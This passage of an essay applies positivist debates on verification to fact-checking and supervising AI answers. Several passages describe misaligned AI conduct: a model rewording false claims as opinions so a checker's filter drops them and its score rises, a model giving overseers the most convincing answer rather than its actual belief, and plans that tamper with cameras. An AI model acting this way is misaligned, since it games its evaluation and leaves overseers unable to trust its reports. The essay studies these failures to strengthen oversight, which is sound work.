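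Carnap had a better answer, which was to treat the choice of a language for science as a practical matter in which "there is no question of right or wrong" (quoted in Sebastian Lutz's 2014 paper *Carnap on Empirical Significance*). A proposal to use a language is neither true nor false, so the principle does not rule it out. Carnap would once have called his example sentence "this stone is now thinking about Vienna" meaningless, but by 1937 he preferred a language in which it is false. The weakness of this answer is that a metaphysician can reject the proposal, and Carnap can then show only that the proposed language is useful.

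Lutz disputes the usual verdict that the whole search for a criterion failed, arguing that a search needs only one success and that Carnap eventually had one. In a longer study, *Criteria of Empirical Significance* (2012), Lutz points out that Church's proof depends on extra premises that combine the sentence being tested with observation statements. If the extra premises may contain only observation statements and analytic ones, the proof fails, and Ayer's criterion amounts to asking whether observations could refute the sentence. Popper's criterion and one of Lewis's turn out to be the same or nearly the same.

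These criteria work partly because Lutz counts every sentence in observational vocabulary as an observation statement, even "no swan is red", which nobody can establish by looking. He also gives up Ayer's main ambition by accepting that a sentence with no connection to observation can still have a meaning. On the criterion he credits to Carnap, metaphysical sentences come out as analytic. The surviving criteria only sort sentences by whether evidence could count for or against them, which is roughly what a fact-checker wants to know.

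### What claim-checkers leave out

A method for checking claims does not need a theory of meaning. A supervisor can understand a forecast about the year 2100, be unable to check it, and mark it as unchecked. Church refuted a rule that was meant to classify every possible sentence as meaningful or meaningless, including sentences a logician had built to break it. A checker can decline to rule on such a sentence without losing anything.

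In Ayer's original wording, as quoted in EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer*, a sentence is significant "to any given person" who knows what observations would lead them to accept or reject it. The reference to a particular person suits checking better than it suits a theory of meaning, where it seems odd, because whether someone can check a claim depends on who they are and what they can look up.

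Splitting also deals with a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised for Ayer. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "this is red", so the whole sentence passes Ayer's test, including the part about the Absolute. A checker who splits the sentence at "and" can pass the first half and set the second aside. The remaining practical problem is what to do with the part set aside.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that sorts sentences before splitting them into claims. A language model keeps a sentence whole, cuts out the part that nobody could verify, or labels the sentence "No verifiable claims" and drops it. Next it looks for ambiguity. If a report credits AI with advances in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have made both advances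 or only one. When the context doesn't settle which, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it, even if other parts are clear and checkable.

Both Claimify and the splitter built by Magomere and colleagues define a fact as something that people can objectively verify as true or false from evidence. Read literally, this is the strong form of the principle and would exclude "arsenic is poisonous". In practice, deciding what counts as a factual claim takes judgement. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained one. The annotators' agreement was 0.44 in their first practice round, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.72, and 0.86 on the sentences they felt sure about. Some of that improvement probably came from settling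 on conventions, as Carnap would have expected.

Models that decide which claims can be verified also make mistakes. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to label claims as unverifiable if they were cut off or relied on a picture or video. GPT-3.5 rejected many checkable claims, so GPT-4 then reviewed all the rejected claims and restored many of them. Both models are old, but a newer filter can make the same kind of mistake, and nobody will notice unless someone reads the claims it rejected.

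It is hard to say how much the filters remove. Magomere and colleagues ran two splitting prompts on Copilot answers with the same small model. FActScore's prompt, which has no filter, gave 72.6 sub-claims per answer, and VeriScore's, which has one, gave 28.0. Most of this gap may have nothing to do with filtering. On single sentences from ChatGPT's biographies, where almost everything is checkable, FActScore's prompt gave 11.1 sub-claims and VeriScore's gave 2.9, a proportionally larger gap. VeriScore's prompt evidently splits text into larger pieces, and the effect of this on the counts cannot be separated from the effect of the filter. Claimify discards nearly all of what it filters out before its final splitting stage, which returned nothing for only 0.8% of the sentences that reached it.

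The discarded sentences can be the ones that matter most. The advice to the patient on warfarin began "Take paracetamol, not ibuprofen". Factcheck-GPT, which Metropolitansky and Larson compared with Claimify, classes imperatives like this as non-claims, so it would not check the only words that tell the patient what to do.

Filtering also lets a model raise its score without becoming more accurate. An answer with eight checkable claims, two of them false, scores 75%. If the model rewrites the two false claims as opinions ("many would see this as a safe combination"), a filter may remove them, and the answer then scores 100%. A checker can reveal this by reporting how much of the answer it left unchecked, along with the share of checked claims that passed.

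### What a reward cannot reach

Training can also neglect what is hard to check. Developers often reward a model for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests or a sum that matches an answer key. The reward does not depend on whether the code will be easy to maintain in five years.

Paul Christiano, who helped devise both amplification and debate, thinks this gap will matter more as models learn more. In his example, developers train a model to predict what a woman called Alice will say next, and they can check each prediction against what she says. To predict well, the model may form a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check that picture against her thoughts. Christiano calls information inaccessible when people cannot check it and training on what they can check does not lead the model to report it.

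The developers could ask the model what Alice is thinking and reward answers that sound plausible and fit everything they know. A model could earn that reward by reporting its picture of her thoughts or by working out which answer the developers will find most convincing, and the developers could not tell from the reward which it was doing. Christiano suspects that training may more easily produce a model that does the second. The model already has everything it needs to predict what people will say, including what they will approve of, but it needs extra machinery to put its picture of her thoughts into words honestly.

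*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case with higher stakes. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the footage is misleading, but people who judge plans by the footage won't ask for it.

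Splitting a question does not obviously help here. A sense that Alice dislikes someone may come from thousands of past cases rather than from separate reasons a person could judge. Christiano doubted that either amplification or debate would be enough on its own, but he called his argument informal and thought it might have holes. For example, people might learn to read the relevant information from the model's internal workings, or use an earlier version of a model to check a later one.

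A claim about Alice's thoughts can be true or false even if no reward that people know how to give depends on which it is. This problem would be much smaller if Ayer had been right in 1936 that claims about another person's experiences come down to claims about behaviour that one could in principle observe. Enough observation of Alice would then settle any claim about her experiences. But his criterion failed, so we can't rely on it for that assurance.

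### Reports of observations

When a judge can check a claim, the check ends in a report of what someone saw or read. The positivists called such reports protocol sentences, after the record a laboratory keeps of an experiment. According to Lutz, Carnap held in the early 1930s that a person tests a scientific sentence by deducing protocol sentences from it and comparing these with their own record. The positivists disagreed about whether the record itself was open to doubt.

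Schlick thought that knowledge needs a fixed point. In his essay *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), he found it in what he called affirmations, such as "here now blue", which a person thinks while seeing blue. Someone who understands the words and is looking at the colour cannot be mistaken. But the certainty lasts only as long as the experience. Once the person writes "Schlick saw blue at noon", the sentence depends on a memory and a clock, and it may be false. Affirmations can therefore end a test with a feeling of confirmation, but nobody can store them and build on them later.

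Neurath denied that any statement was beyond revision. His protocol sentences name the observer and the time, roughly "Otto's record at 3:17: at 3:15 Otto saw a table in the room". If such a sentence clashes with the rest of science, scientists may reject the sentence or revise the science. He compared them to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock. Schlick objected that a consistent fairy tale would then be as good as physics. Hempel, defending Neurath, replied that physics, unlike the fairy tale, fits the records scientists actually produce.

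Most judges of AI answers have only records to go on, such as log files, photographs and quotations. Any of these can be wrong, and, as Neurath argued about knowledge in general, they can be checked only against other evidence that could also be wrong. His protocol sentences, though clumsy, are a good model for recording a verdict. A verdict recorded this way states which judge gave it, when, and on what evidence. If a source is later found to be forged, a supervisor can then trace the verdicts that relied on it.

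Quine rejected the idea that each sentence has its own confirming experiences, but he still found observation sentences useful. He defined them by agreement among speakers, not by private certainty. A sentence is an observation sentence if all speakers of a language would give the same verdict on it when witnessing the same scene. "It is raining" is an example, but "He is a bachelor" is not, because the verdict depends on what each speaker already knows about the man. Which sentences qualify depends on the group, since radiologists may agree at a glance that a scan shows a fracture when other people see only grey.

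One practical test for a leaf claim is to show it to several competent judges with the same evidence. If they disagree, the claim needs to be split further or checked against more evidence. Agreement does not guarantee that their verdict is correct, because they may all make the same mistake.

### What stays fixed during a check

Wittgenstein's last notes, which his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*, are about what people take for granted when they check anything. G. E. Moore had claimed to know for certain, among other things, that he had two hands. Wittgenstein thought that Moore had picked out an interesting kind of proposition but was wrong to call it knowledge, because people normally support a claim to know something with grounds that are more certain than the claim, and Moore had no such grounds for saying he had two hands.

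A historian may check a story about Napoleon without checking whether every document about him is a forgery, and a chemist runs an experiment without wondering whether the apparatus is there. Wittgenstein compared the propositions they take for granted to hinges, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. People hold these propositions fixed by how they check other things, without having proved them first.

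Hinges can be false. One of Wittgenstein's examples was that nobody had ever been on the moon, which he thought all of physics supported. Astronauts landed there the year the notes came out. He had allowed for such changes, and compared what people take for granted to a river bed, which shifts, but much more slowly than the water. Philosophers still argue over whether people know hinge propositions or merely act on them.

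A judge who looks up paracetamol and warfarin in a reference work relies on hinges of this kind. The judge assumes that the book is not a hoax, that the page on the screen is the one the publisher issued, and that "warfarin" names the same drug in both texts. An AI judge also takes for granted much of what it absorbed in training, including things that have since changed. The judge relies on such assumptions when checking every leaf. If one is false, splitting the answer more finely will not expose it, because the judge will make the same assumption about the smaller pieces.

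A supervisor can still test the judge on claims with known answers, but that means trusting whoever wrote the answer key. Even someone with a machine-checked proof relies on the program that checked it.

### Judges who expect the model to be right

The belief that an AI model is usually right can become a hinge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

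In one experiment, 192 people recruited online gave probabilities for the two possible answers to hard questions, before and after talking to GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers. In another experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them on the internet, and some also got the model's advice on how to check its claims. Neither the arguments nor the advice improved accuracy overall, though reading the arguments for both answers did help when GPT-4 was wrong. People who did their own research became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

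That last result is worse than it sounds, because a person who weighs evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers, whatever they believed at the start and even though they will sometimes find misleading evidence. Suppose they are 75% confident in an answer before checking it, which is sensible if the model is usually right, and a search finds a supporting page for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. By Bayes's theorem, finding such a page should raise their confidence to 83%, and not finding one should lower it to 55%. For wrong answers each outcome happens half the time, so their confidence should fall to 69% on average. If it rises instead, they are probably giving too much weight to what they find. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, would have this effect, for example if people searched with words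 from the model's answer and stopped at the first page that agreed.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may have come from participants simply answering when they knew and deferring to the model when they did not. That policy stops working once the model knows everything its judges know.

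Recchia and colleagues also review work suggesting that judges do not become more careful as models improve. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Stronger advisers persuaded judges more often, and the judges' accuracy fell. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way.

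GPT-4 is far behind current models, but a better model makes this weakness harder to detect. If a model is right 98% of the time, a judge who approves everything is also right 98% of the time. Only the judge's record on the other 2% shows whether the judge is checking anything, so a supervisor has to measure that record separately, perhaps by planting false sub-claims. It also helps, where possible, to hide from the judge which answer the model prefers.

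### Supervisors who see only the text

Even an unbiased judge can use only the information they receive. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, try to prove that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't.

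A model that has only the question to go on behaves the same way whether or not the study exists. To be honest with a margin of error ε, it must give the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε if the study exists, and decline with probability at least 1 − ε if it does not. These are different responses to the same question, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Therefore 2(1 − ε) ≤ 1, and ε must be at least 50%. The proof is correct, but it would apply equally to a person locked in a room without books. The error arises because the model cannot look anything up, which has little to do with what the supervisor sees.

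The other theorem allows the model to look things up and asks whether training could teach it to be honest about what it finds. The supervisor can spend only a limited amount on checking each answer:

1. Checking what the model reports about Dr. Yamamoto would cost more than the limit, whether or not the study exists.
2. So the supervisor sees the same text in both cases and has no result from a check.
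3. So the supervisor gives the same reward in both cases.
4. So training changes the model in the same way in both cases, and cannot teach it to report the conclusion in one and decline in the other.

Mason and Anand checked their formal results by machine and acknowledge that the real issue is whether the definitions fit actual systems. They apply the theorem to supervision of models already in use, where every check has to be quick, and exclude the preparation of training data, where people can take as long as they like. The third step also requires that the supervisor never exceed the limit on checking effort, because someone who fully checked one answer in a hundred would see a difference between the two cases. Splitting an answer can also help by bringing the effort for individual checks below the limit. The theorem then covers only the smallest parts that still take too much effort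 to check.

The theorem also does not show that the model must invent things. The supervisor could reward it for declining whenever a check would take too many resources, though the model would then withhold some true answers. Mason and Anand observe that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to none. A claim-checker has a similar effect if it leaves unchecked claims out of the score without a penalty.

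Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem. Mason and Anand tried this with models from four open families. A randomly chosen correct answer came with more stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 28% to 36% of the time, so the models were typically surest when they were making things up. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word as it writes were a better signal. When they were spread over many options, the answer was more likely to be wrong. This measure ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 76% of the time, and it beat the methods that used only text by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points at each of three checking budgets. But it was misleading for invented citations, which the models wrote with more certainty than real ones. The supervisor would still have to look for Dr. Yamamoto's study to find out whether it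 exists.
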